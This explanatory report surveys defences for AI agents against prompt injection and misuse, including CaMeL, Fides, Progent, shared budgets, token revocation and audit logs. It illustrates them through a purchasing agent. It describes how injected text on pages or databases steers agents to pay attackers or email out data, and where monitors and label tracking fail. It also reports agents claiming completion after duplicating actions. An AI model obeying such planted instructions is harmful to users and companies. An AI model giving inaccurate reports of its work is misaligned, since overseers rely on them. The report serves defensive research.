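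A rule that checks whether an account is on the list does not check how the agent chose it. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and what it has influenced. For example, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) records which events depend on earlier ones. When an agent proposes an email that depends on both untrusted text and secret data, the monitor blocks it. An ordinary check on the email tool would have access only to the recipient and the text.

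### CaMeL and the supplier page

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program for the whole task before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The planning model doesn't receive their contents.
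3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a separate "quarantined" model that has no access to the agent's tools.
4. The interpreter tracks the sources of each value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their sources against the security policies.

For Dana's request, the planning model might write this program, simplified here:

```
page = read_page(shop)
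offer = quarantined_model("Find the price and account", page)
pay(account=offer.account, amount=offer.price)
```

Suppose the page contains an instruction to pay the attacker's account. The quarantined model may follow it and return that account number, and the program's last line would then pay the attacker. The model can't also make the agent open Dana's mailbox, because the program has no such step. The interpreter records that the account number came from the page, so a policy that accepts only account numbers from the supplier list blocks the payment. CaMeL needs that policy because separating the two models doesn't protect the account number by itself.

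The planning model could avoid the problem with a different program:

```
supplier = read_supplier_list()[0]
page = read_page(supplier.shop)
price = quarantined_model("Find the pump's price", page)
if price <= 200:
    pay(account=supplier.account, amount=price)
```

Now the account comes from the company's own list. The page can affect the amount and whether the agent pays, but not who gets the money. The policy has to accept a price from the page, because the shop sets its prices. CaMeL permits a page to influence which part of the program runs, an effect Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering".

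The protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. In one test with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their programs, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

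This could also happen with Dana's helpers. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent it with multi-CaMeL, in which one agent sends another its instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model doesn't receive the data.

### Fides and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that gives data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data.

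When the agent combines data, Fides combines the labels. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U. Only people who may read all of the inputs may read the result. Suppose Dana, the finance office and the supplier may read an order form, while only Dana and the finance office may read an email. For a message based on both, the permitted readers are

{Dana, finance, supplier} ∩ {Dana, finance} = {Dana, finance}

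The agent therefore can't send that message to the supplier under a policy that requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. Another policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to act nor the arguments that need protection.

A system can let an agent send data if either condition holds. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies these labels to agents' use of a command line, explains that the agent may then send data to someone outside the permitted readers only if untrusted text can't have influenced the decision. This lets Dana share something deliberately while preventing a web page from making the agent share it.

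If a supplier's page enters the agent's prompt, everything the model produces afterwards becomes untrusted, and Fides would block every payment. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model can extract information from the variables. Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model choose each step as the task proceeds. The planning model can also open a variable, but its prompt then becomes untrusted.

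| What Dana's agent does with the page | Labels when it tries to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the account that the quarantined model found on the page | Decision T, account U | Blocked |
| Opens the page and follows its instruction | Decision U, account U | Blocked |
| Opens the page but chooses the account on the supplier list | Decision U, account T | Blocked |
| Keeps the page hidden and uses the account on the supplier list | Decision T, account T | Allowed |

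These results hold under a policy that requires a trusted decision and a trusted account but accepts an untrusted price. In the third case, the policy blocks a payment that Dana would probably have wanted.

Fides can let through answers that are too short to contain an instruction. For example, the quarantined model could answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the pump is in stock, and the company could allow the planning model to act on that answer. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still be consequential. A "yes" when asked whether a document is approved for release could lead to confidential data leaving the company, so the source of the answer must also have authority to approve the release.

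### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 629 security tests and 97 realistic tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo puts malicious instructions where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack achieved its goal, such as transferring money. Later studies often run 949 combinations of tasks and attacks.

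Shi and colleagues tested Progent with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. Every policy expansion was approved automatically in these tests. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. *Bounded Agents* more recently tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with handwritten Progent policies, and again no attacks succeeded. The model completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack.

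Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each AgentDojo task among several agents to test CaMeL. They configured no security policies, so the results show only the effect of protecting the agents' plans:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
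| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models resist these attacks well even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's result as proof of general immunity, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports much worse results for CaMeL without policies. With the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Turning the policies on blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The difference from the other study suggests that results without policies depend heavily on which attacks are tested.

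In a separate test on industrial maintenance, CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so more capable models seem to handle its restrictions better. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by a further 3.2 points on average.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL prevented all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. For Dana's company, Progent might be the better choice for a 200-euro purchase, where its rules already limit the possible loss. CaMeL would be more attractive for tasks where one successful attack could be disastrous.

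Fides stopped every attack that violated its policies in its original tests with GPT-4o, whereas 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such tests understate the benefit of Fides. They compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that would, in practice, need a person to approve its consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted those approvals as well. They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model receives the labels and policies and can plan around them. GPT-5 produced these results:

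| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

The count assumes that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Users who are used to clicking "approve" would do worse, which is another reason to prefer 7 requests to 52.

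Fides uses more computation because it makes extra calls to the model. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that it costs an average of 1.5 to 3.3 US cents per task with GPT-4o, depending on the type of task. The same label checks without hidden variables cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents, and Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. These sums are trivial for a pump purchase but could matter for an agent that handles millions of short requests.

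### How far to trust the scores

AgentDojo's scoring sometimes counts a harmless action as a successful attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an injected review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel, but AgentDojo recorded a successful attack because the agent quoted the reviews, which contained the other hotel's name.

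The labels in the Fides tests are a more serious reason for caution. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives the test a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which data attackers will use. If Dana's company treats its supplier list as trusted and an attacker edits it, Fides will allow a payment to the attacker's account. Marking everything as untrusted would avoid this mistake but block most useful work.

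The software that tracks labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets "express delivery" to yes, then changes it to no if the supplier's page lists a surcharge. If the page lists none, the value stays at yes and may keep its trusted label because the program never changed it, even though the page influenced the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter.

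### Tasks that require untrusted content

Like Conseca, information-flow control has difficulty with tasks where untrusted text must determine an action. If Dana asks her agent to pay an invoice from a new supplier, the account number has to come from the invoice. A policy that accepts only accounts from the supplier list would block the payment, while one that accepts accounts from invoices would also accept an account from a forged one.

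Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Some of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside. Fides blocked many of them, as its policies required. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four separately designed systems struggled with the same few cases, including a payment made by following instructions in a document. It concludes that these cases reflect a general limit of information-flow defences.

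The checks stop other legitimate work as well. *SPA* (2026) found that turning on information-flow checks in its system eliminated the few successful attacks but reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks ended about 53% of the runs by rejecting the agent's plan, typically because the plan used untrusted output in a protected argument.

CaMeL's fixed programs can also act on the wrong data. In the industrial maintenance test, a helper sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. Because the main agent had already written its program, it could continue without detecting the substitution. Similarly, if Dana's pump is out of stock and a helper returns the price of a slightly different model, the program might buy that model.

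A person can resolve some of these cases by endorsing the data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, which a Prudentia user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. But any malicious instruction in the email becomes trusted too, so the user has to read the whole email carefully. For the new supplier's invoice, Dana could instead call the supplier on a phone number she already has to confirm the account number, then approve only that payment.

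### What a monitor can enforce

In his 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a system can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor has only the steps the program has taken so far and the one it is about to take. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. These properties meet three conditions:

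- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- A violation occurs at a definite point in the run.
- Nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

"Never pay an unapproved account" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually buys a pump" isn't, because an agent that hasn't bought one yet may still do so. "The supplier's page has no influence on the payment" isn't a safety property either. The monitor can't establish it from a single run, which doesn't show what the agent would have done if the page had been different.

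Labels let a monitor check whether data from the page went into the payment, rather than whether the page influenced it. Unlike influence, this can be checked during a single run. Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels can prevent confidential data from flowing directly into public places. It can't prevent every leak, because the agent's choice of action can also reveal information. If Dana's agent reads a confidential budget and then visits only expensive shops, those shops can guess that the budget is large. To block such leaks too, the system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads confidential data.

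The monitor cannot determine Dana's intent, for a simpler reason. Suppose her agent receives the same request, reads the same pages and orders the same 180-euro pump on two occasions, but Dana wanted that pump on one occasion and would have rejected it on the other. A monitor that has only the agent's steps must treat both orders alike. It could distinguish them only if Dana had specified the model in her grant or approval. Shi and colleagues accept a similar limit when they exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour one valid product over another.

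## Shared limits, withdrawal and records

A helper can present a genuine credential for an order that Dana's grant no longer covers. Zhou and Zhang point out that another agent may have used up the limit, an earlier attempt may have gone through, or the user may have withdrawn the grant. The credential contains none of this, so the company also needs a record of what has happened since it issued the credential.

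### Two helpers and one pump

Suppose Dana's agent gives each of two helpers a credential to buy one pump. The purchasing gateway counts the pumps bought for the task and allows an order if the count is zero.

| Time | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Pumps on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Gateway checks its order and finds 0 | | 0 |
| 10:00:01 | | Gateway checks its order and finds 0 | 0 |
| 10:00:02 | Buys a pump | | 1 |
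| 10:00:03 | | Buys a pump | 2 |

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each make a valid purchase for 6 and together spend 12. The paper proposes either a common ledger that checks the total when an agent spends or separate quotas that add up to the budget. Quotas are less flexible because one agent can't use what another has left over. They are particularly awkward for a single pump, since Dana's agent would have to choose the buyer in advance.

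A shared ledger can enforce a limit only if it checks and updates the budget in one step. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, compares two ways for agents to share a budget. In the faulty version, the program checks the budget before a model call and records the amount used afterwards, so other agents can pass the same check in between. In the corrected version, the program reserves the estimated amount before the call. If the budget is 60 units and each call is estimated at 31, only one agent can hold a reservation at a time.

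### Reserving the allowance

For the pump, the gateway could work like this:

1. A helper requests the allowance for one pump. The gateway checks what remains and reserves it in one indivisible operation. Helper 1 gets the reservation, and the gateway refuses helper 2.
2. The gateway stores the reservation with the task, the version of Dana's grant, the payee, the maximum price and an identifier for the purchase.
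3. It sends the order with that identifier and uses the same identifier for every retry.
4. If the supplier confirms the order, the gateway marks the allowance as spent. If the supplier proves that the order failed and can't still go through, the gateway releases the allowance.
5. If no answer arrives, the gateway keeps the allowance reserved.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how releasing an agent's allowance after a timeout can cause overspending. Two workers, A and B, share a budget of two purchases and get one each. B makes its purchase. A sends an order, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B buys again, and then A's original order goes through, which makes three purchases on a budget of two.

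In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one category:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit is in transit while it moves between agents, and quarantined if an agent may have used it but the outcome is unknown. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system can forfeit the unit, making it permanently unavailable. A timeout alone can't make a unit available, so after Dana's order times out, her company has one quarantined pump and none available.

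Zhu and Wang prove that this keeps spending within the budget despite crashes, lost or repeated messages, and network failures. The proof assumes that every purchase goes through a gateway that follows the protocol, that storage is reliable, and that evidence of outcomes is authentic. They checked small cases exhaustively and simulated crashes between two processes, but did not test the protocol in production.

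The protocol gives up some availability to stay safe. If the supplier never reports what happened to the order, Dana may not get a pump until somebody phones to ask. Zhu and Wang also show that when a network splits, the two halves can't both safely use the same unallocated unit, so agents that must keep working through a network failure still need quotas.

### Retrying an order

The purchase identifier is an idempotency key, like the one ScopeGate requires for each order. When a service that supports such keys receives a repeated request, it returns the original result instead of carrying out the request again.

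Without a key, an agent can look for the original order before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this check with nine models and six simulated services. When the original request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

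Better models can't prevent duplicate orders just by checking more carefully. Suppose an agent always retries within time T if it finds no order, and new orders take time λ to become visible. If the original order arrives after a delay δ > T + λ, everything the agent could check before retrying looks the same as if the order had failed, so it retries and creates a duplicate. Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

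In simulations with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When keys were offered for every action and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs led to exactly one action, and the average run took 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 retries with the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

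Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified if a key guarantees protection, or if evidence proves that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. Applied to Dana's order, their analysis gives these numbers of pumps:

| What happened to the first order | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
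| It is still on its way | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It succeeded but isn't visible yet | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first column holds only while the service stores the key, which it did for 24 hours in the tests. The tests also give a reason not to let the model choose the key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt included an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". It did so in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

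### When the agent changes its plan

Ordinary duplicate detection relies on a program repeating the same request. After a timeout, however, Dana's agent might reconsider and order a 195-euro pump from another supplier. The new supplier has no record of the first order, so it can't recognise the second as a duplicate.

A change of plan can also keep the same supplier from detecting a duplicate order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period. This works for an exact repetition, but changing the pump model or passing the order to the other helper produces a new key. The company should instead generate the key from the purchase that Dana authorised. Even then, the key protects against duplicates only at services that share it. The reservation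 prevents duplicates at other suppliers, because the gateway refuses every further order while Dana's single allowance is quarantined.

The records must also be kept outside the agent. Many agent frameworks let operators restore an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a crash. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money, crash, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The restored agent wrote a new reference number, and the simulated bank paid twice in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without restoration, the bank never paid twice. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause such crashes deliberately.

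Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a single-use approval. This happened in both of Zheng and colleagues' trials with a service that checked only the approval's signature. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

### Budgets and forbidden combinations

A shared record can enforce other limits besides a count of pumps. *Bounded Agents* sets six ceilings for each session, including the number of delegations, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost. What earlier agents have used counts towards a helper's limits, so delegation doesn't reset the budget. If Dana's company allowed only one irreversible effect per session, the second payment would fail whichever helper made it.

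The system records the types of action taken in each session. If the rules forbid combining "read confidential data" with "send outside", an agent that has done one can't do the other for the rest of the session. Rules that cover longer sequences can catch an agent that reads a document, writes its contents into another file and then sends that file to a colleague.

The guarantee holds only if the system decides one action at a time. Otherwise, two helpers could each carry out half of a forbidden combination before the system recorded either half. The rules must also be complete. In a test of 544 simulated attempts to steal data, the full set of rules blocked them all, but removing a single pair from the rules let 39.9% succeed. The history also covers only one session, so an agent can read the data in one session and send it in the next.

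The tests don't depend on the model resisting an attack. Xabier Muruaga, who designed the system, inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. Across 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the results were:

| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
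| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a type of action that the task required. In separate tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system reduced the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

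If one helper reads Dana's mailbox and another deals with the supplier, a rule on forbidden combinations would stop the second helper from sending the supplier even the delivery address. This is because the history covers the whole session. The company could exempt this combination in advance, but the rule would then no longer prevent the agents from sending the rest of the mailbox.

### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

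Suppose Dana finds a spare pump and cancels the purchase. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting her agent's token until it expires. If the agent makes v calls per second and the token has L seconds left, the agent can still make

N = v × L

calls. At five calls per second, that is 18,000 calls for a token with an hour left and 1,500 for one with five minutes left. Companies can shorten this period in several ways, shown here with illustrative delays:

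| Method | Calls possible after withdrawal, at 5 per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last five minutes | Up to 1,500 | The agent must keep renewing them |
| A list of withdrawn tokens, downloaded every ten minutes | Up to 3,000 | The service's copy may be out of date |
| Continuous access signals, which notify services of a withdrawal, with a five-second delay | About 25 | A lost notice leaves the token working |
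| An online check before every call | Almost none | Every call waits for the check |
| Tokens that allow 50 calls | Up to 50 | The agent must renew them more often when it works faster |

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that made 100 calls per second. After its authorisation was withdrawn, the agent made 6,000 more calls when its token lasted 60 seconds, 500 when a pushed notice of the withdrawal took five seconds to arrive, and 50 when it was limited to 50 calls. These numbers mostly follow from the assumed delays, but they show the advantage of a limit on calls, which holds however fast the agent works.

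For Dana, what the calls do matters more than how many there are, because a limit of 50 calls is poor protection if the first one pays for a pump. As with policy decisions, her company can use the slower online check only for payments and rely on short-lived tokens for reading supplier pages. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that both online checks and frequent renewal add delay, but payments are rare enough for the delay to be acceptable.

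The company must also decide what to do when the online check is unavailable. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) recommends refusing high-consequence actions in that case, limiting the age of any stored answer and recording which version of the withdrawal data each decision used. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, similarly allows stored answers for low-risk payments but requires a live check for high-risk ones.

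### What withdrawal can and can't stop

Cancelling one token may leave other parts of the work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the token may already have produced further tokens, started a queued job or authorised an operation that never checks it again. The effect of Dana's withdrawal therefore depends on how far the work has got:

| State of the work | Effect of withdrawal |
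|---|---|
| The agent hasn't yet read a file | Stops the read, if the file server checks for withdrawals |
| A helper has its own token | Stops the helper only if the withdrawal covers that token too |
| The order is in the company's queue | Stops the order if the company checks again before sending it |
| The supplier has accepted the order | The supplier has to agree to cancel |
| The order has timed out | Stops a retry, but the original may still go through |
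| The supplier has received Dana's address | None |

A refund can make up for an unwanted pump, but the company can't take back the address from the supplier. Blocking future reads doesn't remove data that its own agents have already copied, so the company needs separate controls on those copies.

### Cutting one link with VERA

Withdrawal is harder when several people use the same helper. Suppose Dana's agent and a colleague's agent both delegate to helper-2, which passes work to helper-3 at another company. Dana then withdraws her agent's delegation to helper-2. If the system cuts off every agent below that link, the colleague loses both helpers as well. If nobody else had delegated to helper-2, both helpers should lose their authority, but a system that covers only Dana's company would leave helper-3's in place.

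Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority. Let G be the graph of delegations, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, such as Dana or her colleague. The agents to cut off are

reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

The affected agents are those that were connected before the withdrawal but not after it. If several people withdraw links together, the system has to remove all of those links before it works out which agents are affected. Otherwise, when Dana and her colleague both withdraw, the system might keep helper-2 active both times because it still finds the other person's link. In tests on random graphs, handling such withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

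VERA's designers also replayed delegations from 500 runs of controlled workflows in the agent framework LangGraph. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cutting off everyone below the withdrawn link gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the boundary of one organisation gave it 49.0% of the time. VERA was right every time, but its own rule defined the right result, so the test mainly shows how often the simpler methods differ from that rule. In a graph with 2,000 agents, calculating the result took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signed evidence took 464 milliseconds. A service does this work when it receives a withdrawal, not on every call.

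The method assumes that one remaining path is enough to authorise an agent, which would be wrong for a purchase that needs two approvals. It also relies on organisations to sign truthful lists of their delegations, and it doesn't deliver withdrawal notices or determine which purchases helper-2 may still make. Helper-2 can keep buying for the colleague, so the payment service has to check which grant each order was made under and refuse any made under Dana's grant.

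### What a record has to contain

If the finance office later asks whether the purchase was authorised, it needs more than a log entry that reads "payment allowed". A sufficient record for the pump would contain:

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana | Who made the grant |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, through helper-2 | Which programs acted for her |
| Process | The running copy of helper-2 and its key | Which copy to investigate |
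| Task | Pump purchase 4711 | Whether this order belongs to her request |
| Grant version | Version 2, one pump for at most 200 euros | Which limits applied at the time |
| Decision | Allowed at 10:14 under payment rule 8, for 180 euros to an approved supplier | What the system checked |
| Effect | Supplier's confirmation of one pump | What actually happened |

The grant version matters if Dana changes her mind. If she lowers the limit to 150 euros at 10:10, the 180-euro order at 10:14 is no longer authorised, although it would have been authorised at 10:09.

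The gateway in Bounded Agents writes a record before it allows an action, and refuses the action if it can't reach the log. Every action through the gateway therefore leaves a record, but that record can't include the outcome because it is written before the action happens. The company needs to mark the outcome as unknown until the supplier replies, and then add a second entry.

### Tamper-evident logs and missing entries

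The people who run the system may want to change its records after a mistake. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking its entries with hashes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, recordᵢ)

If someone changes "180 euros" to "80 euros" in entry 2, h₂ no longer matches. Recalculating h₂ breaks the link to entry 3, and so on through the log. An administrator who can rewrite the entire log could recalculate every hash or remove the latest entries. The company can guard against this by regularly storing the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the whole log.

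Large logs often store their hashes in a tree, so an auditor can verify one entry without downloading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes.

None of this shows that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the software wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, because nobody had altered the entries afterwards. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Dana's company should therefore compare its log with the payment service's records, which would include a payment missing from the company's log.

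The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In Li's tests, agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. The model writes its report from the text in its prompt, which may contain no sign of the first order, especially after a restoration, so omitting the duplicate need not involve deception. Text from a malicious page can also influence the report, as it influenced the purchase. The agent's account can still help investigators decide where to look.

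### Full records and privacy

A log detailed enough to settle disputes can itself become a privacy risk. To find out whether an agent sent a supplier only Dana's address or her whole mailbox, an investigator needs the text of the message. Keeping that text in the log creates another copy of its contents, which more people may be able to read.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the operator disclose entries individually. aiAuthZ can also erase old contents without breaking the chain, because its hashes cover a short fingerprint of the contents instead of the encrypted text. The record of each decision remains, including its time and outcome.

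Erasing message text doesn't remove all the sensitive information, and it makes later investigations harder. The remaining entries can still reveal that Dana was buying parts on a particular day, and someone could identify a short, predictable value, such as a price, by computing the fingerprints of likely candidates. The company can prevent this by adding a random secret before computing the fingerprint, provided it erases the secret too. Once the text is gone, the company can still prove that its system allowed a message to the supplier, but it can no longer show what the message said. It could keep payment details for as long as someone might dispute the order and erase message texts sooner, but a leak discovered after the texts were erased would be much harder to investigate.

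## Permission from the owner of the other system

The grant, the spending limits and the records all belong to Dana's company, but the shop her agent visits belongs to a supplier. Dana can lend the agent her own permission to use the shop, but she can't add to it. If the supplier gave her an account on the condition that a person does the buying, she has no permission to send an agent.

In the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had no such permission to pass on. Dana's case is harder because she has a right to shop with this supplier, and the disagreement is over whether that right includes using an agent.

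### A tool or a visitor

On one view, the agent is a tool, and users may choose their own tools. Shops have never chosen their customers' browsers, and blind customers don't ask a shop's permission to use a screen reader on its site. This reasoning supports the presumption against blocking agents that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes.

On the other view, the agent is a separate visitor, and the owner may turn it away even if a customer sent it. An agent chooses what to click, can place orders faster than any person, and may follow instructions planted by an attacker. The company behind it may also collect information about the shop and the customer. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and argues that such services should operate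 openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

Neither comparison fits every agent. Dana's agent decides which pump to buy, which a browser doesn't do, and it works only for her company, whereas a delivery app is a business with its own interests. A program on Dana's computer that fills in an order form is fairly close to a browser. A service that stores thousands of customers' passwords and shops from its own servers is closer to a delivery app, and the other system's owner has more reason to want a say.

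### "Without authorization" in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It is mainly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. The Act doesn't define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned Power, a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, Power sent promotional messages through Facebook to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, ruled that the users' consent may have authorised Power's access at first, but not after the letter.

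The court compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him from the building, the key doesn't entitle him to go back in, because he needs permission from both the friend and the bank. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had valid credentials, but department policy prohibited using them for private purposes. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the database whatever his reason. It described the test as whether the gates are "up or down", but did not decide whether a contract or policy can block access or only a technical barrier can.

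Under that test, Dana wouldn't break the law just by using her account for a purpose the supplier dislikes. The Ninth Circuit later concluded, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), that viewing a public page with no login probably isn't access "without authorization". The supplier would therefore have a weaker claim if the agent only read its public catalogue than if it logged in to place an order. Neither ruling settled whether an agent that logs in with a customer's account counts as the customer or as someone else.

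### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

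On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* because Perplexity had continued to access Amazon's systems after Amazon's cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect.

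On 4 August, a panel of three judges cancelled it. Their decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for navigating the site.
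4. The assistant follows them in the user's browser.

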